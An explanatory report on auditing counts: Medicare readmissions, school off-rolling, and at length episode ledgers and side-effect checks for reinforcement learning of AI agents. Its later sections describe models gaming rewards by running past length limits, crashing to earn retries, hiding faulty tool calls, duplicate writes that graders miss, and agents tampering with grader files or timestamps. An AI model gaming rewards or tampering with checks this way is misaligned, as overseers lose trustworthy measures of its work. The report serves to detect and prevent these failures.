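A conservation check counts every visit in a category equally, although the care can differ a good deal. Medicare's claims don't record whether an observation patient was in a specialised unit or in an emergency department bed, so moving patients out of the readmission count could have been harmless or could have denied some of them the care they needed.

Khera and colleagues found that, among heart failure patients, 13.2% of those readmitted died within 30 days of discharge, compared with 9.7% of those who only visited an emergency department and 4.5% of those who only had an observation stay. This comparison is weak evidence, because doctors presumably admit the sickest patients. The trends over time are more informative. If hospitals had started to turn away patients who needed admission, deaths should have risen among those treated in emergency departments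 or observation units without being readmitted. The trend in deaths didn't change in either group when the programme was announced or when penalties began.

The death rate after heart failure rose by 0.05 percentage points a year, but the rise began before the programme and occurred among patients who received no hospital care after discharge. Nearly half of the patients who died in that group had gone from the hospital to a hospice. Patients treated in emergency departments or under observation, without being readmitted, accounted for fewer than 10% of all deaths after discharge.

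The count did move, but that doesn't show that patients were harmed. Wadhera and colleagues, some of whom had earlier linked the programme to more deaths, also found no significant change in mortality between 2012 and 2015. However, Khera and colleagues couldn't establish why heart failure patients died without returning to hospital. Patients could also be harmed financially, since an observation stay can cost them more than an admission. Four of the five researchers also develop performance measures under contract with CMS.

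### Stays that never entered the total

Adding up all return visits still misses those by patients whom the hospital first kept under observation, because the count begins only after an inpatient stay. Sabbatini and colleagues therefore included observation stays both as first stays and as returns. Under Medicare's definition, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points between the period before the programme and the period after penalties began. With observation stays included, they fell by 0.66 points.

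Most of that correction came from the returns. Counting observation stays only when patients came back already reduced the fall to 0.72 points. The first stays mattered more for the comparison with other conditions:

| Observation stays counted | Fall, targeted conditions | Fall, other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.48 | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| As returns only | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
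| As first stays and returns | 0.66 | 0.76 | −0.10 |

In the comparison group, the share of stays under observation rose from 14.1% to 21.3%. About 14% of observation patients came back, compared with 19% of inpatients, so the group's overall return rate fell as their share grew. Medicare's definition excluded observation patients, so its return rate did not reflect this fall. The programme's apparent advantage disappeared once auditors effectively added the missing cases back to both groups.

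*Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* (2021) reports that the programme doesn't count 18% of rehospitalisations, or 155,553 cases. The reasons the paper lists cover 188,430 cases, so the breakdown and the headline figure must use different counts. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2025), which also includes emergency visits, suggests that the programme still leaves out some return visits, since 27% of 11,633 return visits were emergency visits or observation stays.

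The readmissions programme continues, and McDermott+'s *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule* reports that CMS has added a measure to it. CMS (2026) also adopted another measure of excess days in acute care after a hospital stay, but in a separate programme that cuts payments to hospitals for failing to report data, not for poor results.

### Pupils who leave the school roll

Checking that totals add up doesn't reveal when people have left the population altogether. In England, a secondary school's published exam results cover the pupils on its roll in January of Year 11, a few months before they take their GCSE exams at about 16. A school can therefore raise its results by pushing weak pupils out before that date, a practice called *off-rolling*. Those pupils are missing from both the categories and the total, so the two still match.

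FFT Education Datalab, an education research group, instead began with everyone who had spent time at a school since Year 7, when pupils are about 11. It then gave each pupil a weight according to how long they had stayed:

reweighted pass rate = sum of the weights of pupils who passed / sum of all weights

For pupils who finished in 2014/15, this lowered the average school's pass rate by 1.6 percentage points. At 125 schools the rate fell by at least five points, and at one it dropped from 61% to 44%. For a drop that large, a school with 100 finishers would need about 77 leavers who had stayed for half the time on average, assuming every finisher had been there throughout and no leaver passed. High-scoring pupils who joined late could account for some of the drop, since they also get a low weight.

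Official exclusion figures would have shown few of these moves. Schools permanently excluded 4,790 pupils in 2014/15, while about 32,000 a year left the rolls of mainstream schools. In the year group that finished in 2014/15, nearly 20,000 leavers never appeared on the roll of another state-funded school. Only 6% of them achieved five good GCSEs, compared with 57% of pupils in mainstream schools. Omitting leavers can also distort national figures. Tes' *Disadvantage gap widens when rolled pupils counted* reports that including them widened the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others from 25.6 to almost 27 points in 2018.

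FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) repeats the exercise with 2023/24 results, using Progress 8, a score that compares pupils' exam results with those of others who had similar results at the end of primary school. Scores changed by no more than 0.1 at 2,420 of the 3,134 schools (77%). Six schools' scores fell by 0.5 or more, which is at least half a grade per subject. The exclusion makes little difference to most schools, so an average over all schools would hide its larger effect on a few.

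A large fall doesn't prove off-rolling, because families may emigrate or a nearby technical college may admit pupils at 14. UK Data Service's *Who's left?*, by the researchers who produced these figures, says that data alone can't establish whether a particular move was off-rolling, so they can't say exactly how many were. Missing results add uncertainty. When FFT Education Datalab recalculated the scores for everyone who had started Year 7, it could find no destination for about 24,000 pupils and assumed that they had achieved nothing. That assumption is probably too harsh for pupils who took exams abroad.

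The researchers acknowledge that the weights also leave some incentive to remove pupils. A full stay is 14 terms. If a pupil leaves after 12 terms, the school sheds 2/14, or 14%, of that pupil's weight, compared with all of it under the current rule. If the pupil leaves after three terms, the school still sheds 79%.

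## Accounting for every episode in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a total that relabelling can't change, which is the number of episodes the system launches. An auditor can require each of them to end up in exactly one of eight rows:

launched = passed + failed + truncated + timed out + invalid action + environment error + grader error + filtered

A developer who tracked only passes and failures would have missed Composer's broken tool calls, because the discarded examples counted as neither. A ledger kept for each task and model version would have shown the broken calls as a rise in invalid actions.

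### Keeping the ledger

| Row | What ended the episode | Can the model cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Passed or failed | The grader returned a verdict | Yes, through its work |
| Truncated | The model reached a limit on tokens or steps | Yes, by writing or doing more |
| Timed out | The clock ran out | Yes, but so can a busy cluster |
| Invalid action | The software couldn't read a tool call | Yes, at almost no cost |
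| Environment error | The sandbox or its server failed | Sometimes, for instance by using up the memory |
| Grader error | The grader gave no usable verdict | Sometimes, through what it submits |
| Filtered | The trainer removed a graded episode | Through its grade, length or style |

The number of launches should come from the scheduler that starts the episodes, because the trainer may have no record of an episode that dies early. Some episodes fit two rows of the ledger. If a program loops until time runs out and the server then crashes, the ledger should count the episode as a timeout, because that happened first, and note the crash.

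Episodes that the trainer filters out already have a grade, and the ledger should keep it. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with Python code. Under ordinary training, the tool-call error rate in correct attempts levelled off at about 15% for one model and 10% for another, because an attempt with failed calls still earned the full reward if its answer was right. The team therefore generated more attempts than it needed, then kept the correct ones with the fewest tool errors and formatting faults and a random selection of the wrong ones. The model can't exploit this filter to hide its failures, because wrong attempts are removed at random. But a tool-error rate computed after filtering would look better even if the model made as many errors as before.

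Filters can also remove a much larger share of attempts from one source than from another. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected successful bug fixes from two larger models to train a smaller one by imitation. They removed attempts that were very long or contained unreadable calls, along with tasks that the larger models always or never solved. From one collection of tasks they kept 7,157 of 10,861 successful attempts (66%), and from another 2,462 of 18,398 (13%). A single total for the filtered row would hide this change in the mix of sources.

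If episodes are long, the table needs another row for attempts that are still running. In training Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues let a group of episodes start under one version of the model and finish under a later one. An auditor can assign each episode to the version that started it, but must then wait for the slow episodes to finish. Short episodes finish first, so an early count would understate truncation and timeouts.

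Zarov and colleagues audited their run every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They extracted one record per session, with every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. They then checked three conditions over the whole run:

- No session has more than one terminal result.
- The environment accepts no result after the terminal one.
- Every reward is a finite number.

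The first two conditions matter because up to nine agents work on a task together and share the sum of their rewards. If two agents submit the same solution and the environment grades both, the group can earn its reward twice. The team moved 48 environments to a software release that allows only one final result per session. It also found the opposite fault in 24 environments, where an input the grader couldn't grade ended the episode.

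A single infinite reward makes the group's mean infinite, so none of the group's advantages can be computed. Some episodes with infinite rewards can be real outcomes rather than corrupt data. In tasks where agents manage money, a natural reward is the logarithm of final wealth, which is minus infinity when an agent goes bankrupt. Dropping episodes with infinite rewards would therefore exclude bankruptcies. Zarov and colleagues instead use a formula that gives an episode that ends in bankruptcy an advantage of about −3.87 before scaling, the lowest value the usual group-relative advantage can reach in a group of 16.

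### Why accuracy on finished episodes can mislead

The following numbers are invented. Two versions of a model each attempt 1,000 episodes with a limit on length, and nothing else goes wrong.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 300 | 280 |
| Failed | 300 | 120 |
| Truncated | 400 | 600 |
| Accuracy on finished episodes | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy on all episodes | 30% | 28% |

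A chart of accuracy on finished episodes would show a gain of 20 points, although the later version solves fewer tasks. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, derive the relation between the two accuracies. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a truncated answer gets 0 because it never states a result. The average reward is therefore

overall accuracy = P(finished) × accuracy if finished + P(truncated) × 0

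The last term disappears, which leaves

overall accuracy = share not truncated × accuracy on those answers

For the invented versions, this gives 0.6 × 50% = 30% and 0.4 × 70% = 28%. The auditor can also use the identity to split the change between its two factors, multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other. The fall in the finished share lowered the product by 0.2 × 60% = 12 points, and the rise in accuracy on finished answers raised it by 20% × 0.5 = 10 points, for a net loss of two points.

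The identity holds for each task separately and for all episodes pooled together, but not for averages across tasks. For example, every attempt at an easy task might finish, with 90% right, while 20% of attempts at a hard task finish, with 10% of those right. The overall accuracy, averaged across the two tasks, is (90% + 2%) / 2 = 46%. Multiplying the average finished share, 60%, by the average accuracy on finished attempts, 50%, gives only 30%. The ledger must therefore record each task separately.

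A fall in accuracy on finished answers doesn't always mean a model is getting worse, either. When He and colleagues began training one of their models with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, around 40% of its answers were truncated. Over the first 100 steps, accuracy on finished answers fell sharply while overall accuracy rose, mainly because far fewer answers hit the limit. Many of the newly finished answers were probably to harder problems, which would have lowered accuracy on finished answers.

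### An experiment with three treatments

He and colleagues were worried that a penalty for truncation would teach the model to write shorter answers instead of better ones. They compared three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, with 16 attempts per problem and the same limit of about 8,000 tokens:

1. **Penalise.** Truncated answers count as wrong and take part in the update like any other answer.
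2. **Mask only.** Truncated answers still count as zeros in the group's mean and standard deviation, but their own advantage is set to zero.
3. **Remove and mask.** Truncated answers have no advantage and also drop out of the mean and standard deviation.

The kind of masking used determines whether training rewards the model for finishing its answers. The table applies the standard formula to an invented group with 4 correct, 6 wrong and 6 truncated answers.

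| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Average of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.35 |
| Mask only | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Remove and mask | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty, finishing is worth 0.92 more than truncation on average. With masking only, it is worth 0.35 more, because the truncated answers still lower the mean that finished answers are compared with. If the truncated answers are also excluded from the mean, finishing has no advantage on average, and a wrong answer gains 0.82 by running past the limit.

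The results followed the same order. Under remove and mask, accuracy on finished answers kept rising, but the share of truncated answers also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He et al. call this "a form of reward hacking". With the penalty, overall accuracy rose, although accuracy on finished answers dropped sharply at first. Masking alone also produced the early drop and the rise in overall accuracy, and its results generally fell between those of the other two.

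The model that had learned to overrun hadn't become worse at mathematics. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which answers rarely reached, all three versions scored the same on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems. So the gain in accuracy on finished answers disappeared when nearly every answer finished. Another possible reason, according to He et al., is that masking left fewer answers to learn from in each update.

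They chose the penalty for their final models. During the first stage of training for one of these models, its average answer under the larger limit shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy. When they later raised the training limit, answers grew longer again and accuracy improved, so the early penalty hadn't prevented the model from learning to give longer answers.

### The case for masking

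The argument for excluding truncated answers is that their zeros can be wrong. A model may reason soundly for 20,000 tokens and be one line from the answer when it reaches the limit. *DAPO* (2025), an open training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats the penalty on such answers as noise that can obscure whether the reasoning was valid. Masking these answers raised the method's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 and made training more stable. The published curves for the combined length treatment show accuracy and the randomness of the model's choices, but not the share of answers truncated, so we can't tell from them whether truncation grew.

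The two experiments used different models and token limits. *DAPO* trained a base model, with no earlier training on long reasoning, and allowed up to 20,480 tokens. He et al. allowed about 8,000 tokens for a model when related models averaged over 10,000 on AIME problems. When answers already tend to exceed the limit, truncation is the easiest way for a failing attempt to avoid being counted. That may explain part of the disagreement between the results, but not all of it. In the earlier experiments on overlong answers, masking helped one model when limits were tight and stopped helping when they were loose, which is the reverse of what this explanation predicts.

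*DAPO* also introduced a rule between masking and a flat penalty. It adds a length penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one:

- up to 16,384 tokens, no penalty
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens, (16,384 − length) / 4,096
- beyond that, −1

An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and loses 0.5. A correct answer that stops at the limit scores 0 and a short wrong answer scores −1, so the reward doesn't favor giving up on a problem the model can solve. A wrong answer that reaches the limit scores −2, so a model that is going to be wrong scores higher if it stops early.

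This incentive disappears if the trainer also masks truncated answers. A wrong answer just under the limit would score almost −2, but one that ran over would be excluded from the update. The published comparison added the soft penalty to a run that already masked truncated answers, and the score rose from 38 to 41. Anyone copying the recipe should therefore check whether the mask is still on.

A third approach is to reward unfinished episodes for partial results. Zarov and colleagues concentrated on tasks where a partial result has a meaningful score, such as the share of tests a program passes or the points earned in a game. An episode that reaches the time limit keeps the reward it has collected. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training, so discarding unfinished episodes would have wasted a lot of work. However, a mathematics problem with a single final answer usually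 has no partial reward to collect.

### Scoring each way of stopping

Besides reaching a length limit, an agent can end an episode by giving up, ceasing to respond, or declaring success, and each ending needs a score. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaPtain*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm by writing code. The model can send at most 60 requests per episode and is supposed to declare when it has finished. The table gives the reward for each ending, before smaller penalties and partial rewards, and the number of test episodes that ended that way before and after reinforcement learning. The counts are calculated from the published percentages of 240 episodes.

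| Ending | Reward in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved and declared | 1 | 125 | 162 |
| Solved but not declared | 0.25 | 8 | 15 |
| Not solved, declared anyway | −0.3 | 17 | 5 |
| Not solved, not declared | −0.1 if a budget ran out, otherwise 0 | 90 | 58 |

Such a scheme sets an implicit confidence threshold. If q is the probability that the task is solved, declaring earns q − 0.3(1 − q) on average, and continuing until the budget runs out earns 0.25q − 0.1(1 − q). Declaring is therefore better whenever q is above about 21%. This threshold is low, yet false declarations fell from 17 to 5, which suggests the model had become much better at the tasks or at judging its own work.

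The gap between the last two scores gives a failing agent a small incentive to quit, since stopping gets 0 and trying until the budget runs out gets −0.1. A developer may want this, because hopeless attempts use computing time. But an agent that is too pessimistic will abandon tasks it could have solved, so the ledger should have separate counts for these two endings.

Solved but undeclared episodes rose from 8 to 15 even as the model improved. Later, after about round 340 of training, the share of tasks solved held at around 65%, but the share both solved and declared fell from about 60% to 44%. A metric that recorded only whether the task was solved would have stayed flat throughout this decline. The agent kept measuring and re-checking scenes it had already solved until it ran out of requests. Fan and colleagues trace this to the critic, the network that predicts the chance of success.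 It gave every solved scene a value near 1, so it assigned no credit to the decision to stop. They released the version from round 300.

Another stop condition led to the kind of displacement described earlier for blocked exploits. Each episode was limited to 60 requests, but one request could contain several arm movements. Before reinforcement learning, successful episodes averaged 0.69 movement commands per request and failed episodes 0.78. These averages later reached 1.05 and 1.39. The team responded by adding a small penalty for failed actions and for actions well above the usual number for the task. An auditor should therefore record how much of every budget an episode used, including budgets that don't end the episode.

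Avalon-M1 used both penalties and masks for faulty tool calls. Zarov and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.1 per token to the last turn with a malformed call, and 0.05 per token to steps whose calls raised an error. But if a call appeared inside the model's private reasoning, where the software doesn't look for calls, they masked that turn. Because these similar errors were scored differently, a model could in principle avoid the penalty by putting a faulty call in its private reasoning. Zarov and colleagues don't report that this happened. Plotting the rates of penalized calls and masked turns on one chart would be enough to notice it.

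They also masked episodes that earned exactly zero in some environments where rewards could be positive or negative, to discourage inaction. The effect depends on the group's mean reward. In a group with rewards of −3, −1, 0 and 0, the mean is −1, so doing nothing would have an advantage (reward minus the group mean) of +1, which the mask rightly removes. With rewards of +3, +1, 0 and 0, the mask instead removes an advantage of −1, so idle agents avoid punishment in a group where acting earned more than doing nothing. The auditor can check how often this occurs by counting masked idle episodes separately for groups with positive and negative means.

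### Errors that look like failures

Scoring every lost episode as zero would close these loopholes, but it would create the false zeros that Zarov and colleagues warn about. A small invented example shows how harmful such zeros can be when they correlate with behaviour.

A coding model passes 60% of the time if it runs the full test suite before submitting, and 50% of the time if it submits at once. But the full suite needs so much memory that the sandbox crashes in 20% of the episodes where the model runs it, and the environment gives those episodes zero reward. Running the suite is then rewarded only 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the time, so training favours submitting at once, although it is the worse method. If crashes affected both methods equally, they would be rewarded 48% and 40% of the time, and training would still favour running the suite.

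Such faults are common. Zarov and colleagues fixed 49 environments where failures, including memory limits and stalled servers, killed sessions. They also fixed 34 with wrong grades or broken tasks, and 11 with faults in grading by language models, such as replies without a verdict. Some environments had more than one problem.

False zeros can also change which tasks the model practises. Avalon-M1's training system sampled environments more often when their average reward was changing, in either direction, because a change usually means the model is learning. A broken grader that suddenly returns zeros also changes the average. One very large drop could make a previously stable environment's sampling weight about 1.5 times as high, based on the published formula and settings. The system would then collect more episodes from the environment with the broken grader. An alert on a sudden rise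 in zeros would catch this sooner than a chart of average reward over the whole run.

Developers can also drop the crashed episodes or retry them. Dropping them restores the careful method's 60% if crashes are unrelated to whether the attempt would have passed, but it also gives a failing model an incentive to crash. Retrying is the fairest way to treat an accidental crash, but if the model can cause crashes, each retry gives it another chance to pass. A model that passes 30% of the time, crashes whenever it is failing and gets three tries would pass 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of its tasks. If the ledger counts every retry as a separate launch, the pass rate returns to 30%.

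Timeouts are hard to attribute because the time an episode takes depends partly on how busy the cluster is. Zarov and colleagues avoid this with *derived latency*, a clock that calculates how long the recorded steps would take under fixed reference conditions. Other jobs on the cluster don't affect it, so a timeout reflects what the agents did, and the trainer can score it without giving zeros for delays the cluster caused.

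### When it is safe to exclude an episode

The experiments and cases above support excluding an episode only if the policy could not have influenced the cause. A power cut in the data centre meets this test, but truncation doesn't, because the model decides how much to write. Errors from the locked-down compartment that Zarov and colleagues rejected would also have failed it, since an agent could have disabled the compartment and turned every grade into an error.

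For many causes, nobody knows in advance whether the policy has any influence, so the rule needs a test. The auditor can first check whether the share of excluded episodes rises during training. A rise from 2.0% to 2.6%, with 10,000 episodes in each count, is about 2.8 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. But attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so the auditor should also check that the rise isn't confined to a few tasks.

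Errors can rise for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a busier cluster or a new batch of tasks. To check for this, the auditor can keep running a few hundred episodes with an old, frozen version of the model on the same machines and tasks. If errors rise for both versions, the infrastructure or the tasks are probably responsible. If they rise only for the version in training, its behaviour is the likely cause, even if no one has found the mechanism.

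The next check is whether exclusions increase with task difficulty. Infrastructure failures should affect easy and hard tasks about equally, while exits by a failing model should be more common on hard ones. The auditor should rank tasks by the frozen version's overall pass rate, because the current version's pass rate among graded episodes already depends on which episodes were excluded. Length limits will rarely pass this check. In Song and colleagues' data, success rates fell steadily as attempts took more turns, and most of the solved attempts took between 20 and 60 turns. Grading only the attempts that finish within a tight limit therefore tests the model mostly on easier tasks.

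This check can also give a false alarm, because harder tasks often run longer and use more memory, which makes them more likely to fail by accident. Rerunning the last few actions of excluded episodes in a fresh sandbox helps identify which failures were accidental, since a crash that repeats probably comes from the actions.

When the trainer ends episodes early, exempting some of them lets the auditor measure what would have happened. Fan and colleagues save time by stopping an episode when the critic's estimated chance of success stays below 2% for five requests in a row. This cuts 24% to 26% of episodes, and each receives a reward of −0.1, the same as an episode that exhausts its budget. They never cut episodes on the eight hardest tasks or in a control slice of 5% of episodes. No successful episode in the control slice met the condition for a cut.

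The strength of this result depends on how many episodes it is based on, which Fan and colleagues don't specify. One round has 256 episodes, so its slice has about 13, of which perhaps three would have been cut. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. Over all 300 rounds, the slice would include about 3,840 episodes and roughly 960 potential cuts. If none of those succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3%. The slice also has to continue throughout training, because the critic changes with the policy and may start making new mistakes.

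They select their slice by a fixed rule, not at random. A fixed rule is adequate if it is unrelated to the task and the model's behaviour, but a random draw is easier to defend. Either way, the model shouldn't be able to tell which episodes are in the slice, because it could then behave differently in them.

The same method would show how many truncated answers would have been right, which is the number missing from the dispute over masking. The developer lets a small random share of episodes continue well past the limit and keeps them out of the training update. In the invented example, suppose 25% of the earlier version's truncated answers turn out to be correct, and 10% of the later version's. The full success rates are then 30% + 0.4 × 25% = 40% and 28% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%, so the later version really is worse. If the two percentages are swapped, the full rates are 34% and 43%. The later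 version then solves more problems but needs longer answers to do it, and the developer should consider raising the limit before penalising the model for reaching it.

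## Checking what an agent changed besides its target

The ledger records how each episode ended, but an agent can still do damage in an episode counted in the passed row. It might issue the refund a customer asked for and also erase the customer's phone number. If the grader checks only the refund, the rest of the database belongs to the complement, and the agent can change it without affecting its score.

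Computer scientists describe a correct result with two conditions. The *postcondition* requires the requested change, and the *frame condition* requires everything else to stay as it was. To test the frame condition, a grader has to compare the states before and after the episode.

### Comparing two snapshots

The auditor copies the state, runs the agent, lists every difference, subtracts the changes that the task permits and inspects the rest. Suppose a shop's database has tables for orders, refunds and customers, and the task is to mark order 17 as returned and refund its $40. Before the episode, the task's author writes an *allowed-change list*:

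- order 17 changes from "delivered" to "returned"
- the refunds table gains exactly one row, for order 17 and $40
- the "last updated" time of an order may change

After the episode, the comparison finds five differences:

| Difference | On the list? |
|---|---|
| Order 17 is now "returned" | Yes, required |
| Order 17 has a new "last updated" time | Yes, ignored |
| New refund of $40 for order 17 | Yes, required |
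| Another new refund of $40 for order 17 | No, the list allows only one |
| Customer 5 has no phone number | No |

A grader that checked only the target would pass this episode, because the order is marked as returned and a $40 refund exists. The two leftover differences show that the shop paid twice and lost a phone number. The list needs the words "exactly one", or both refunds match the same entry and the duplicate goes unnoticed.

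*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) grades 224 office tasks this way, using copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its software sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. Each required change has an expected count, and each task can list fields to ignore. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero, however much of the work the agent completed.

Two controls make the list easier to write. If the auditor leaves the environment running without an agent, any differences come from the environment. If the auditor runs a correct solution twice from the same snapshot, the fields that differ between the two results are probably timestamps or random identifiers, which the auditor should exclude from the comparison.

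### Duplicate writes in AppWorld

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, such as a payment service and a music player. To detect collateral damage, its tests check which tables changed and whether existing records survived. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) found that some of these tests miss extra copies of a requested change.

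One task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. The tests match each new request to an expected share by its recipient, but they don't count the requests. A run that sends the last request twice passes, because the duplicate has the same recipient as the original.

Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates, and repeated the last write in each. In 11 templates, this added no write. The tests caught the duplicate write in three of the other five templates but missed it in the dinner template and in one that adds songs to a queue. Adding a test of the number of new records to each of those two templates rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. The original tests were much better at finding missing or incorrect work and rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had planted it.

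Abrich confirmed that a repeated write had taken effect by using AppWorld's counters for each table, which go up whenever a write adds, updates or removes a row. Counters like these could also expose an agent that deletes a record and then restores it, which a comparison of two snapshots would miss. But the counters don't compare values, so they can't replace the snapshots.

The gap affects training as well as testing. Three published reinforcement-learning methods, including the one in *Explore More, Drift Less*, compute their rewards from AppWorld's test results. Each trains on 90 tasks, the size of the released training set, which contains the three dinner tasks. A run that sends a duplicate request earns the same reward as a correct run, so training neither encourages duplicates nor corrects a model that sends them, for instance when it retries after an unclear response.

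Of 249 older runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call and six left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed, nine of them on a test that required exactly one request, so none of them benefited from the gap. Abrich designed the edits after reading the tests, so the result of two templates out of five doesn't estimate how often AppWorld misses side effects.

### Comparing the whole database

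Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, avoid separate tests for each kind of damage. Their benchmark gives agents customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. It compares the entire final database with a single correct outcome:

reward = (database matches the correct outcome) × (replies contain the required information)

Each factor is either 0 or 1. An extra refund or a missing phone number would make the databases differ, so the agent would fail. Yao and colleagues define a match as an identical database, which also rules out changes to unrelated state, although Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench doesn't check for them.

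This method works only if the task has one correct outcome. If a customer has two credit cards and doesn't say which should get the refund, two competent agents could leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customer's instructions until they found no more ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for problems. They also warn that an agent can earn the reward and still break the rules, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

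Comparing final states also can't distinguish a correct refusal from an empty reply, because both leave the database unchanged. Some τ-bench customers ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a policy of always returning empty replies passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. On the airline set, this policy outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which passed 35% of the tasks.

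Benchmarks should therefore report the two groups of tasks separately. If an agent passes 60% of the airline tasks, including all the impossible ones, it has passed only 22 of every 62 tasks that need a change, or 35%. Youden's J can combine the two groups' success rates into one score, which is zero for an agent that does nothing. But J can't distinguish an agent that read the fare rules and refused from one that crashed. To tell them apart, the grader has to check whether the agent looked up the ticket and explained the refusal.

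Checking the replies for required text isn't always enough, because the agent may include that text without understanding it. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks by printing the whole database, because the output contained the required text and the grader didn't check the rest.

Several benchmarks from 2026 also grade the final state. In UI-TAU Bench, introduced in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), agents build a form for the user, and the final database must exactly match the correct one. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer while conditions change. It checks separately that the target is correct, that exactly one action was committed and that nothing else changed, so a duplicate like the one in AppWorld should fail. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adopts τ-bench's comparison but acknowledges that checking the final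 state doesn't measure how efficiently the agent worked or how well it dealt with the user.

According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi also checks for side effects when training its models on professional tasks, with scoring criteria that include negative checks for unintended changes to unrelated files or databases. If each check covers a particular file or table, whoever writes it has to anticipate where damage might occur. Comparing the environment's full state before and after the task would also find damage that nobody expected. Xiaomi should be able to do this, because it stores all state locally and can restore each environment to a fixed starting point.

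### Quantities that should not change

When comparing everything is too slow, or a task has too many valid outcomes to list every allowed change, the auditor can check a *conserved quantity*, a total that no legitimate action in the task can change. This applies the conservation check within a single episode.

| Domain | Quantity | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Tests collected and run | A patch that stops some tests from loading | A test rewritten so that it always passes |
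| Finance | Account balances plus fees | Money that appears or disappears | A payment to the wrong person |
| Physics simulators | Energy, mass and momentum | Motion without a cause | A design that obeys physics but does the wrong job |

Suppose a software project has 200 tests, of which 40 fail. If a patch stops the file with those 40 from loading, the pass rate rises from 80% to 100%, but the number of tests collected falls to 160. The auditor should compare the tests' names as well as their number, because an agent could replace a failing test with an easy one and keep the total at 200.

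A project's existing tests can check the frame condition too. Xiaomi's coding tasks include tests that should pass both before and after the fix. If one of them fails afterwards, the agent has probably broken something that used to work. To make sure the requirement is fair, Xiaomi first confirms that the reference fix, if the task has one, passes all of these tests.

For money, checking that the total is unchanged does not catch a transfer to the wrong account. If two accounts hold $500 and $200, a $100 transfer with a $1 fee leaves $399 and $300, and the bank receives $1. The total is still $700, and it would be the same if the agent had sent the $100 to the wrong account. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes a similar weakness in generated checks for tasks that span several applications. Of 135 final checks, 76 referred only to values computed during the run, so they could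 accept results that were consistent with each other but wrong. The remedy was to compare the final outputs with a known correct answer.

Physics simulators have been open to this kind of exploit for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1990s experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm designed a braking system for landing aircraft. The algorithm found settings that made the braking force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator calculated almost no stress on the aircraft and gave the design a perfect score.

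An energy balance check could have exposed the error. A 20,000 kg aircraft landing at 60 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 20,000 × 60² = 36 million joules. If the aircraft stops, the brakes have to absorb most of this energy, but brakes that apply zero force absorb none. Simulators make small rounding errors even in runs without an exploit, so the auditor should measure those errors first and set the check's tolerance just above them.

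### Keeping the comparison out of reach

A comparison is only reliable if the agent can't alter the evidence. In WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, a script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field that the task didn't mention. But when the agent finishes its work by submitting the form, a new page loads and the flag usually disappears.

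Abrich filled in an extra field in 36 otherwise correct runs and called the grader once after submission. All 36 passed. Calling the grader after every field helped, but all eight runs in which the last field filled in was a text field or a link to another record still got the full reward. The browser probably registered the change only when the agent clicked to submit, and the new page then erased the flag marking it. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the grader rejected all 12 runs with an extra edit and accepted all 12 correct ones.

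The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained had administrator access to their sandbox, so they could have tampered with the evidence by rewriting almost any file, including the compiler and the inputs to the grader. The team therefore checks the files from a server outside the sandbox. After setup, the server saves a listing of the important files with each one's *change time*, which the operating system updates whenever the file changes. It later fetches a new listing and compares the two.

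An agent can reset a file's modification time, the date that most programs display. It would have to set the system clock to fake the change time, and the sandbox doesn't allow that. The server repeats the comparison after grading, before it gives credit, so it should also catch a file that the agent replaces during grading.

Zarov and colleagues considered checking the tools from inside the sandbox by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. This would be circular, because the agent could also replace the program that computes the hash. Uploading a clean checker wouldn't help either, since the agent controls the shell that runs it and could restore the original files during the check.

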